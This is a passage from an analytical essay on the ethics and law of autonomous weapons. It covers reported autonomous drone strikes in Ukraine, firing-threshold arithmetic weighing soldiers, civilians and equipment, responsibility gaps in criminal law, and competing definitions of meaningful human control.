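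Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so he has a commercial reason to present them as effective. PCWPlus reports that his current company took no part in the test, although he says he has first-hand knowledge of it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the account. Drones without a data link may leave few records to check. Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets autonomously in the final stage of an attack, so officials have a reason to stay silent if the account is true.

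ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a German report from the same week, presented the story as an arms producer's claim. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, was writing that the drones had killed at least two combatants. None of the later reports add an independent witness.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

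The evidence is better for the drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that brought the case to wide attention. Ukrainian officials and experts told the newspaper that the drone was one of about six flying together, none transmitting radio signals. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

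The officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. On it they found terrain images that could keep the drone on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to choose its own target, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

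Much of this depends on claims by one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it made the modules, but this does not establish what software they ran. The lack of an antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. Evidence that it chose its own target comes mainly from the Ukrainian experts' description of its code.

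If their account is right, the drone hit a building on the way to its target, so bad target recognition did not cause these deaths. A better target profile or a stricter confidence threshold would have made no difference. A working abort condition might have helped, such as one that kept the warhead from exploding if the drone lost its route, but nobody has reported whether the drone had one.

The settings could not have made the attack lawful either. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its military use makes it a military objective, and a camera that recognises a propane tank cannot determine whose vehicles the station supplies. People had to establish that before launch and assess the likely harm to customers and passers-by.

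Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That distinction matters for liability, but it leaves out that the operators reportedly also selected the petrol station. Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) give the same impression that the drone acted on its own. If the operators meant the drone to hit any of the tanks at that one station, it might count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, because they had chosen the specific group of targets, even though no one could call the drone back.

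## Who bears the risk when a machine fires

The people who launched the drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia risked only equipment. If the patrol leader at the tree line holds fire, he risks the patrol's lives, and that danger is the main reason for letting the patrol shoot at someone who may be a farmer. How much the danger justifies depends on whether soldiers must take risks to protect civilians.

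### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed an order of priority for protecting people when armies fight terrorists. According to *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011), an army should first protect its own civilians and those in territory its state effectively controls, then its soldiers, then foreign civilians outside that control. The Israeli military never officially adopted the doctrine, but three chiefs of staff expressed support for its principles, according to INSS's *Determining Norms for Warfare in New Situations*.

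*Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (Kasher and Yadlin, 2016) starts from what a state owes its soldiers. A soldier is a citizen in uniform, in Israel often a conscript, and the state must be able to give him a compelling reason for risking his life. Kasher and Yadlin accept defending the country as such a reason, but not sparing a terrorist's neighbours, at least where the state has no effective control and has already warned them to leave. They call the extra risk to soldiers "excessive" and put the main blame for harm to civilians on the terrorists who hide among them. They do want armies to make an effort to spare the neighbours, and in a June 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books they pointed to more than 150,000 warning phone calls in Gaza. But they held that this effort need not include putting troops in danger.

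The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied with four cases. In each, Hezbollah fighters seize a kibbutz and Israeli troops have to retake it. The civilians inside are Israelis in the first case, and in the others they are visiting American supporters of Israel, American protesters against its policies, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. None of these differences seems a good reason for the soldiers to take less care, so they should run the same risks in all four. Kasher and Yadlin objected that Israel has effective control of the kibbutz. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army in control of a place has no need to attack it.

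Luban's argument seems the best on this side. Armies exist to protect their own citizens from enemy violence, which may justify favouring those citizens in a rescue. But here the danger to civilians comes from the soldiers' own fire, and the duty not to kill bystanders doesn't depend on their nationality, just as a driver must be as careful abroad as at home.

Neither side can specify how much risk is enough. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, says that "some risk" is the best guidance a philosopher can offer. He argues that Kasher and Yadlin must also accept some extra risk, because they accept proportionality, which sometimes rules out the form of attack that is safest for the troops. They count protecting troops as part of the military advantage, which lets an army justify more harm to civilians. But there must be a limit to how much that protection counts, or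 proportionality would forbid nothing.

### What the dispute does to the threshold

Luban uses a First World War case to show how soldiers trade their own risk against that of civilians. Frank Richards, a British soldier, had to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. He shouted a warning first in case there were civilians inside, although Germans could have come out shooting. Luban supposes that a grenade without a warning injures everyone in the cellar, that a warning saves any civilians, and that warning Germans gives Richards a 50% chance of injury. If one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, each warning exposes him to an average 5% risk of injury.

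Luban compares this with the certain injury of anyone in a civilian cellar and gets a ratio of 20 to 1. The ratio is 18 to 1 when averaged over all ten cellars, with one person in each. Richards could therefore justify silence only if he counted his own injury as worse than 18 civilian injuries. If he counted them equally, he should still shout unless more than two-thirds of the occupied cellars held Germans. Luban adds that the size of the risk matters as well as the ratio, since a 50% chance of injury is too much to demand of anyone.

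In the firing-threshold formula, the dispute is about the size of M, the loss from a successful attack, relative to W, the loss from hitting a harmless person. Neither pair of writers gives a number, so this example uses a factor of two. For the fair shot at the tree line, where e is 0.8 and h is 0.5, equal weights gave a threshold of 38%. If a soldier's death counts twice as much as a foreign civilian's, roughly Kasher and Yadlin's view, the threshold falls to 24%. If the civilian's death counts twice as much, roughly Margalit and Walzer's view, it rises to 56%. Both pairs were arguing mainly about bystanders beside a known fighter. Shooting a farmer by mistake may be worse than harming a bystander, because the patrol aims at him, so both thresholds could be too low.

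Public opinion doesn't settle the ratio. *Not Just a War Theory* found that most Americans would risk their soldiers' deaths to prevent a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, but still heavily favoured protecting the soldiers. *Inconstant Care* (2022), from the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, summarises surveys in which Israelis were more likely than Americans or Britons to put their own forces first. The researchers linked this partly to a belief that Israeli soldiers do not consent to the risk.

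McMahan argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that priority for soldiers could apply only to those fighting a just war, if to anyone. This limit makes the priority hard to use as a general rule, since most armies believe their cause is just.

### Taking the soldier away

Now suppose the gun on the mast replaces the patrol, and nobody is near enough for the attacker to hurt. A successful attack destroys only the gun. If a gun costs $500,000 and a life is valued at $10 million, losing 20 guns is as bad as killing one harmless person, so M falls from 1 to 0.05. The threshold is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 93%.

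In the earlier example, two independent sensor alarms at the edge of the field gave an 87% probability of an attacker, which was enough for the patrol to fire but isn't enough for the gun. A third independent alarm would raise the probability to about 99%, and the gun's owner can usually wait for it. At 95%, the patrol should fire immediately, but for the gun a second look is still better unless the attacker has more than about a 58% chance of striking first.

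Kasher and Yadlin have no obvious reason to reject the higher figure. Their case for a low threshold depends on the state's duty to its citizens in uniform, and the state has no such duty to a gun. Even someone who values a soldier's life at ten times a foreign farmer's can agree that the farmer matters more than a machine.

A permission that self-defence justifies for a patrol therefore does not carry over unchanged to an unmanned weapon. Because the American standing rules also cover designated property, a commander might overlook this, treat shots at the gun as a hostile act, and give the gun the patrol's 38% threshold. If the gun then fired at people who were as likely to be farmers as fighters, it would do about 12 times as much harm as it prevented.

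### Arkin's case for robots that hold fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, predicting that robots will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. His first reason is that robots need not protect themselves when they are unsure of a target, so they don't have to "shoot first, ask-questions later". He also expects robots to have better sensors, feel no fear or anger, and avoid the scenario fulfilment that misled the crew of the Vincennes. As evidence of human failings, he cites a US Army survey from Iraq in which 17% of soldiers and marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

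The survey measures attitudes, so it can't show how often soldiers shoot the wrong person or whether a robot would do better. Arkin's first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on much progress in AI. Even a gun with mediocre sensors can hold fire. But this describes what the owner could do, and an owner who wants to save equipment or kill more fighters can set the threshold for firing low.

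The argument supports all unmanned weapons, not only autonomous ones. A person operating the gun from a distant bunker is as safe as one who has switched it on and left, and can hold fire just as long. Arkin's case for autonomy therefore depends on his other reasons, about sensors and judgment. He accepts that these need proof, and in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020) he supports a moratorium until such weapons are shown to be safe and effective, and a ban if they can't reduce harm to civilians.

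### When people are still at risk

The 93% threshold holds only if the attack endangers the gun alone. Many unmanned weapons guard people, and losing one may leave a unit exposed.

| What a successful attack costs | M | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier's life | 1 | 38% |
| The gun alone | 0.05 | 93% |
| The gun, with a one-in-five chance that its loss gets a soldier killed | 0.25 | 71% |
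| The gun and ten people sleeping behind it | 10.05 | 6% |

The same gun might need a threshold of 6% at night and 93% by day, when the camp is empty, and someone has to change the setting. Haque's minimum would rule out 6%. The owner can also change M directly. If an alarm gives the ten people time to reach a shelter, the owner can raise the threshold again.

An attacker who escapes may kill someone later. Suppose the chance of this is 50%. We set e at 0.8 partly because shots that miss can drive a rifleman into cover, but he can still come back tomorrow. If the shots have only a 30% chance of killing or disabling him, the threshold is about 72%. Simply adding 0.5 to M would bring the threshold down to 53%, but this would wrongly treat driving him into cover as preventing the later killing.

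This reason for firing also goes beyond self-defence. It applies to any suspected fighter, even one walking home, so under the standing rules the gun's owner could fire only if a force had been declared hostile and there was good evidence that the person belonged to it.

### Fewer mistakes per shot, more shots

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per shot can still kill more civilians if its owner uses it more. Suppose patrols fire 100 times a year and hit a harmless person in 10% of cases, for a total of 10 victims. Unmanned guns cut that rate to 2%, but because firing no longer puts troops in danger, commanders place guns in many more fields. The guns fire 1,000 times a year, and the number of victims doubles to 20.

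This is acceptable under the formula. With h at 0.5, a 2% rate means that 40 of the 1,000 shots were at harmless people and 960 at real attackers. With e at 0.8, those 960 shots saved 768 guns. At 20 guns to a life, that is worth about 38 lives, more than the 20 people who were hit. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject either valuing a life at 20 guns or weighing people against equipment at all.

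The calculation also assumes that the guns had to be there. Luban points out that troops can often detour or withdraw instead of fighting. Danger to soldiers is a strong reason to do so, and an army that risks only machines has less reason to stay away.

The evidence from drone warfare, most of which concerns drones with human pilots, doesn't show that a safe crew makes fewer mistakes. An earlier study by Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst, found that drones in Afghanistan were ten times as likely as crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties in an engagement. In Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis explains that this doesn't mean drones caused more casualties in total, because they carried out far fewer engagements. The same blog's *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that drones released 5.4% of the coalition's air weapons in 2010. If they also carried out 5.4% of the engagements,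 they would have caused a little over a third of the civilian casualty incidents. Many drone crews were also supporting troops on the ground, as in Uruzgan, so M included those soldiers' lives.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, put the gap at about thirty to one for strikes that kill a civilian. Its figures for crewed aircraft came from Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, and differences in targets and counting may explain part of the gap.

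Pakistan comes closer to the case where only equipment is at stake, and strikes there can be compared before and after the near-certainty rule. Owen Bennett-Jones, using data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that 371 strikes killed between 416 and 953 civilians before President Obama announced the rule in a May 2013 speech, and that 42 strikes killed at most six after it. Civilian deaths per strike fell from at least 1.1 to at most 0.14.

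Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) set out to measure the rule's effect in *Double Standards*, and concluded that it drastically reduced civilian casualties, according to Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*. They date the rule's adoption to 2011, so comparing casualties before and after the speech puts some of the change in the wrong period. In *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes*, Lushenko says the research found no trade-off with security in these strikes, but he expects difficult trade-offs where soldiers are in danger. That difference fits the recalculated threshold. The reported drop in casualties also shows the limit of Arkin's argument, because drone crews had been just as safe in the years when the strikes killed hundreds of civilians.

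Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025, up from 226 in 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *FN melder om kraftig økning i sivile tap i Ukraina* (2026) reports another 418 deaths in the first half of 2026. These figures don't include the number of flights or separate mistakes from deliberate attacks. Total casualties, including injuries, grew about 2.2 times in 2025. If the number of flights grew faster than that, each flight killed or injured fewer civilians on average than the year before.

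Counts of deaths and injuries leave out some of the harm to civilians. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes mobile phone data from Yemen showing that American drone strikes drove many civilians from their homes even when no civilians were killed or hurt. Better aim does little to prevent this displacement, and each additional strike can add to it.

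## Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose the patrol fires into the smoke and kills a farmer who was trying to get out from under the trees. At another field, the gun on the mast returns fire under the same rule and kills a second farmer. Both families will want to know who is responsible and why it happened. The first family can ask a soldier, but the people who made the important decisions about the gun may have made them months earlier without ever seeing the field.

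### From the soldier to the author of the rule

The soldier knew that shots had come from the trees and that someone was moving near the spot. He could have held fire or asked someone who knew the local people, as the American snipers in Afghanistan could have asked the police officers beside them. The patrol leader also knew whether there was a drone in the truck and whether the patrol could pull back. The general who wrote the permissive rule knew nothing about this farmer but was best placed to judge the overall risk. If one shooting in ten hits a harmless person, each patrol can expect its own shot not to, but the general can be almost certain that, across all patrols, some farmer will die. The general could have required an observer or banned such fire near villages.

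All three can be responsible at once, but each can blame the others. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) draws on the American military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. In one case, a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, a ground commander authorised the strike after receiving confirmation that no civilians were there. Afterwards an analyst wrote in a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the casualties, and the military later called any civilian deaths accidental. The commander could blame the confirmation. Hathaway and Khan also describe strikes in which the person who estimates casualties may feel that the commander forced them to give an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the figure was sound.

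### The people behind the gun

More people stand behind the second farmer's death, and they knew different things.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built the target profile | Which shapes the software had learned from | Added farmers carrying long tools |
| Tester | The error rate on the test range | Tested where attackers are rare |
| Officer who set the threshold | How much doubt the setting allowed | Set it higher |
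| Official who approved the gun | What the test report covered | Restricted it to similar places |
| Commander who switched it on | That farmers crossed the field every day | Warned them, or left the gun off |

Perhaps none of these people knew enough to see the problem. In the earlier calibration example, a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of an attacker on the test range but only 16% at the field, where nearly everyone is harmless. The tester knew about the range and the commander knew about the field, but only someone who knew about both could have worked out that the gun would mostly shoot farmers. An army can fix this by making one named official check that the threshold suits the place where the gun will be used. If it doesn't, the responsibility belongs at least partly to whoever designed the approval process.

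The decisions behind an autonomous weapon's shot also come earlier than a soldier's. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that the interval between authorising a weapon and its attack lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what it did. The patrol's general can say much the same about a rule written last year, but a soldier still had to decide whether to shoot this particular farmer.

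### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control and know enough about. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

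Machines that learn while in use upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses this to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the choice depended on what the rover learned after it landed. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and he doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines.

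This applies most clearly to a gun that keeps learning after it is deployed. An army can remove that source of surprise by freezing the software after testing. Frozen software can still fail unexpectedly because, as Matthias notes, people can test a neural network but can't look inside it to see what it hasn't learned. But a commander who knows this can choose where to use the gun.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war, using a more extreme case. An aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but acted for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the buyer of the risk, or if the machine's later experience led to a choice they couldn't have predicted. It is also unfair to blame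 the officer who sent the aircraft if the machine really chose its own target. And it is hard to see how anyone could punish a machine.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because someone must be able to answer for each death in war. Otherwise people treat their enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead never learn who was responsible or what the reasons were. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that would make this normal.

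### Is the person who launches it responsible?

The simplest reply is that the commander who switches on the gun accepts the risk. Sparrow considers this reply and compares the commander to an officer who fires long-range artillery knowing that shells may land off target, and who is responsible if they do. He grants that the comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but thinks it fails for one that makes its own choices.

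The gun on the mast has no goals of its own, so on Sparrow's account its commander is probably responsible. The comparison with artillery is imperfect, though, because a gunner knows roughly where stray shells will fall, while the commander may not know that the gun misclassifies hoes as rifles. The commander's share of responsibility therefore depends on what the testers found and passed on.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's gap even for more independent machines. They compare these machines to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed him are, because they gave a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it. They give the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and forced them to fight.

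They then divide the responsibility as people do for a bridge. A regulator sets how reliable the bridge must be, the engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, he or she is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is, since the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. For a weapon, the regulator would decide how often it may attack the wrong person, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions that standard assumes.

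This leaves a smaller gap, because if the standard allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be blameworthy for that one death. Simpson and Müller accept this if the weapon exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if the risk is as low as the technology allows. Guns can fail the first condition even if they make fewer mistakes per shot. In the earlier example, they fired ten times as often, and the number of victims rose from 10 to 20.

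### Why an honest mistake often goes unpunished

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a war crime. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed in the Katanga case that recklessness, or foreseeing a harmful outcome and accepting the risk, is not enough.

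Heller (2023) explains in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. His commander is usually not liable either. A military commander can be guilty of failing to stop crimes he should have known about, but in this case the soldier committed no crime. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 staff and patients, the military disciplined 16 people but found no war crime, as Hathaway and Khan recount.

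Hathaway and Khan find that several other international courts have accepted recklessness as enough to convict, though not consistently. This matters for unverifiable threats because a soldier who fires at someone he thinks is 40% likely to be a threat is not making an honest mistake in Heller's sense. He thinks the person is probably harmless and fires anyway. Under the Rome Statute he might well go free, while a court that accepts recklessness could convict him.

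Automation could make recklessness easier to prove. Few soldiers think in percentages, and one who has shot a farmer can often say sincerely that he mistook the farmer for a rifleman. The officer who set an automated gun's firing threshold has no such defence, because the setting is a written record of how much doubt the officer accepted.

This has limits, because every weapon sometimes hits the wrong target. If firing despite a known 2% chance of error were a crime, most artillery officers would be guilty, so a court would have to decide which risks were unjustified. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an argument by Marta Bo, a researcher on international criminal law, that even a recklessness standard would often not be met, because working with an autonomous system changes what people are aware of when they act.

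A supervisor may also see the mistake coming and do nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon meant for tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. Whether failing to stop it is a crime may depend on how the law defines the offence. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes directing an attack at civilians, whereas the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury. A person can more easily commit a crime defined by its result by doing nothing. Under either definition, it would be unfair to blame a supervisor who had two seconds to react.

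### Which gaps are new

Under the law on honest mistakes, nobody is guilty when a soldier mistakenly kills a civilian. Heller uses this to answer critics of autonomous weapons, who often object that nobody will be guilty when a machine unexpectedly kills one. Heller argues that this gap in criminal responsibility counts against the machine only if it is larger than the one armies already have.

By that test, a more accurate weapon can still make things worse. Suppose one of the patrols' ten wrongful killings in a year is reckless enough to punish, so nobody answers for the other nine. If the guns kill 20 people, all through unforeseen errors, nobody answers for any of them. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, adds that the comparison may be impossible because armies lack statistics on human targeting errors. She accepts that an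 accountability gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable.

Some critics argue that when many people contribute to a weapon, each can blame another. Heller replies that having more people involved also makes it more likely that one of them knew of a flaw. If a weapon kills police because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones, the officer who switched it on may not have known it would do so, but the programmer who tested it may have. Prosecutors also don't always need to identify the culprit. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Orić case that a commander can be guilty if the unidentified culprit belonged to a unit under his control.

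Heller is right that having many people involved doesn't automatically hide who is guilty. But his example works because one person had all the relevant knowledge. At the field, the tester and the commander each had half of it, and his answer doesn't cover that case. This kind of gap existed before automation, as Baghuz shows, but building guns in one country and using them in another will probably make it more common.

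An autonomous weapon's first mistake can also be much larger than a soldier's. Heller points out that a commander who didn't foresee a soldier's first crime will find it harder to plead ignorance after the second, and that the same is true of a weapon. But 100 guns with the same software could all misread the same kind of water tanker before anyone hears about the first attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes a similar point about speed, that a weapon may do harm before its commander sees any warning sign.

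Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems had taken over much of the flying but responsibility stayed with the pilot. She also worries about people who approve a machine's suggestions. Lavender, an Israeli system, helps nominate people as targets. According to a press report Bo quotes, one source who used it spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male. An investigator could easily find the user's approval in the records and overlook whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough. When Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

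### What the state still owes

States have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. One way to follow this principle is to hold the state responsible when no individual is guilty. Pacholska argues in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) that the state is always responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon. For weapons that could rewrite their own rules beyond the limits people had set, she suggests treating them as agents of the state, much like its organs.

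Hathaway, who wrote the article's proposals for reform without Khan, also thinks states matter more than individuals here. She argues that punishing more people won't reduce errors caused by a faulty system, and she would emphasise the state's legal duty to correct systems that repeatedly kill civilians by mistake. This argument suits the gun particularly well, because jailing the commander at one field would leave the same software running at 99 others, while the state's duty to correct it would cover every field.

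Holding the state liable could bring the farmer's family compensation and perhaps an explanation, but not a person who accepts having made the decision, which Sparrow thinks they are also owed. They may not even get the explanation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could keep all the records international law requires and disclose none of them at home.

### When nobody saw what the weapon saw

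Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that these replies fail for weapons that operate out of contact. Once jamming cuts a drone's link, he writes, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, even after the strike. Liability then depends only on what people entered before launch, when they showed the software a category of target rather than the actual object. International criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

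The part about intent seems right, although the general who wrote the patrol's rule has the same protection. The general was almost certain that some farmer would die but had no particular shot in mind. Counting only the decisions made before launch is not new either, because an artillery officer can't change anything once the shell is in the air. But a shell lands within a minute or so near a place the officer chose, while a drone may search for an hour.

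A weapon's design partly determines what evidence survives. Jamming cuts the link but doesn't erase a drone's memory, and investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered terrain images and target code from the wreckage. Armies could require a protected recorder, like the one in an airliner, although the enemy will often reach the wreckage first. Heller expects orders and programming to leave digital traces, which would help convict someone who deliberately set a weapon on civilians. After an honest error, the traces may contain only what the sensors measured. At the field, that would be a warm shape near a muzzle flash, and somebody would still have to ask in the village who had died.

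People watching a strike don't guarantee good evidence either. Hathaway and Khan list reliance on inadequate video and incomplete strike logs among the failings of American investigations. But the lack of evidence is a particular problem for Simpson and Müller's solution. They compare some systems to a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. Regulators need results from many patients to tell whether the drug is as safe as it should be, and one dead farmer likewise doesn't show whether a gun attacks more civilians than its standard allows. If the army never checks whom its guns hit, it can't claim that a death was one of the few errors the standard permitted.

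### The soldier who might not fire

Replacing a soldier with a machine also removes someone who might have refused to shoot. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than people. They object that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. They borrow an example from Walzer. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because a man in that state no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him.

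For Shany and Shereshevsky, a soldier's choice not to shoot matters whether the reason is pity, morality or a whim. As long as a person decides, an enemy in the sights can hope to be spared. A machine that attacks every lawful target would remove that hope. It could also make war bloodier, because soldiers now use only part of the force the law allows.

Heller thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and keeps his temper. Most modern killing happens at a distance, and a crew bombing from 25,000 feet can't see the faces of people it might pity. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but he believes they obey far more often. He cites figures from Vietnam suggesting that about 90% of soldiers will shoot at the enemy in combat. If the other 10% held fire out of mercy, that would have spared many people, but the figures don't show their reasons.

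Mercy can also lead to harm. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have murdered prisoners, though nobody knows what he did.

Orwell could see the man's trousers, but a patrol shooting into smoke can't see anything that would make it feel pity, so automating that kind of fire loses little mercy. Automating the decision about the shepherd on his phone loses more, because the French commander would have spared him. Heller says compassion cannot prevent mistaken killings. That seems too strong here, because a soldier reluctant to kill may look again and notice that the man is harmless.

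Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that the objection would weaken if machines could hold back as people sometimes do. They see few signs that states plan to build such machines. A high firing threshold is a crude version of this restraint, since a gun that fires only at 93% certainty or above will spare many fighters it could lawfully shoot. But it spares them because the evidence is weak, so it would still shoot a fighter it identifies beyond doubt, even where a person might show mercy.

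Heller also points to roboticists who think they could program a weapon to reject an order to attack civilians. The weapon would reject the order only if it recognised them as civilians, and it wouldn't question a bad rule. In Gaza, reservists questioned their commanders about the firing zone, and some soldiers later described the orders in public. The army that owns a weapon also owns its logs and can withhold them.

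## What the comparison shows about human control

The commander who switched on the gun and the general who wrote the patrol's rule both made their decisions before anyone shot from the trees. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about whether decisions made this early give people enough control over a weapon. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers already shoot into smoke under orders written far away, and few people call that a loss of human control.

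### Rival definitions of control

The British group Article 36 popularized the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over each attack. It wanted the people responsible for an attack to have adequate information about the target area and about why a system had proposed a particular object as a target. It also wanted a person to start the attack with a deliberate act, and someone to be accountable for the outcome.

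Heather Roff and Richard Moyes expanded this in a 2016 briefing paper. They asked for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and for users who have accurate information about the weapon, the place and the result they want. They also asked for timely human judgment, a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards. They focused on individual attacks because commanders have to make legal judgments about each attack. If one activation could cover a week of shooting across a province, a commander could authorise it without judging any particular attack.

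In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control, neither of which requires anyone to be near the trigger. The tracking condition requires the system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A gun on a six-hour timer fails the tracking condition if it keeps firing after a ceasefire begins in the second hour. It may fail the tracing condition if the tester knows only how it behaves on the test range and the commander knows only the conditions in the field.

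The American standard uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who thought carefully about the field before switching on the gun might satisfy this standard for the whole day.

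In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would put the phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment. This looks stricter than the directive, since a weapon can be designed to allow judgment that nobody uses. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would look like.

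British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO policy to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Forty-two states used "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The gun on the mast would probably fail Article 36's standard, because nobody starts each attack, but it could pass the American one. Whether it met the philosophers' standard would depend on what the people behind the gun knew and whether they could still stop it.

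### The argument from present practice

The defenders' reply can be set out as an argument:

1. Soldiers already fire, under rules that other people wrote, at things they cannot verify.
2. States regard this fire as being under human control.
3. A machine can apply the same rule to the same evidence.
4. So the machine's fire is under no less human control than the soldiers' fire.

Ekelhof's ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons*, part of a study involving more than 50 military practitioners, provides the best factual support. It follows an F-16 pilot on a mission to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, the recommended bombs, the aim points and a weather forecast. The pilot then flies to an area from which the bombs can reach the compound. Cloud hides the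 ground, so the pilot doesn't try to confirm the target by sight. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite signals.

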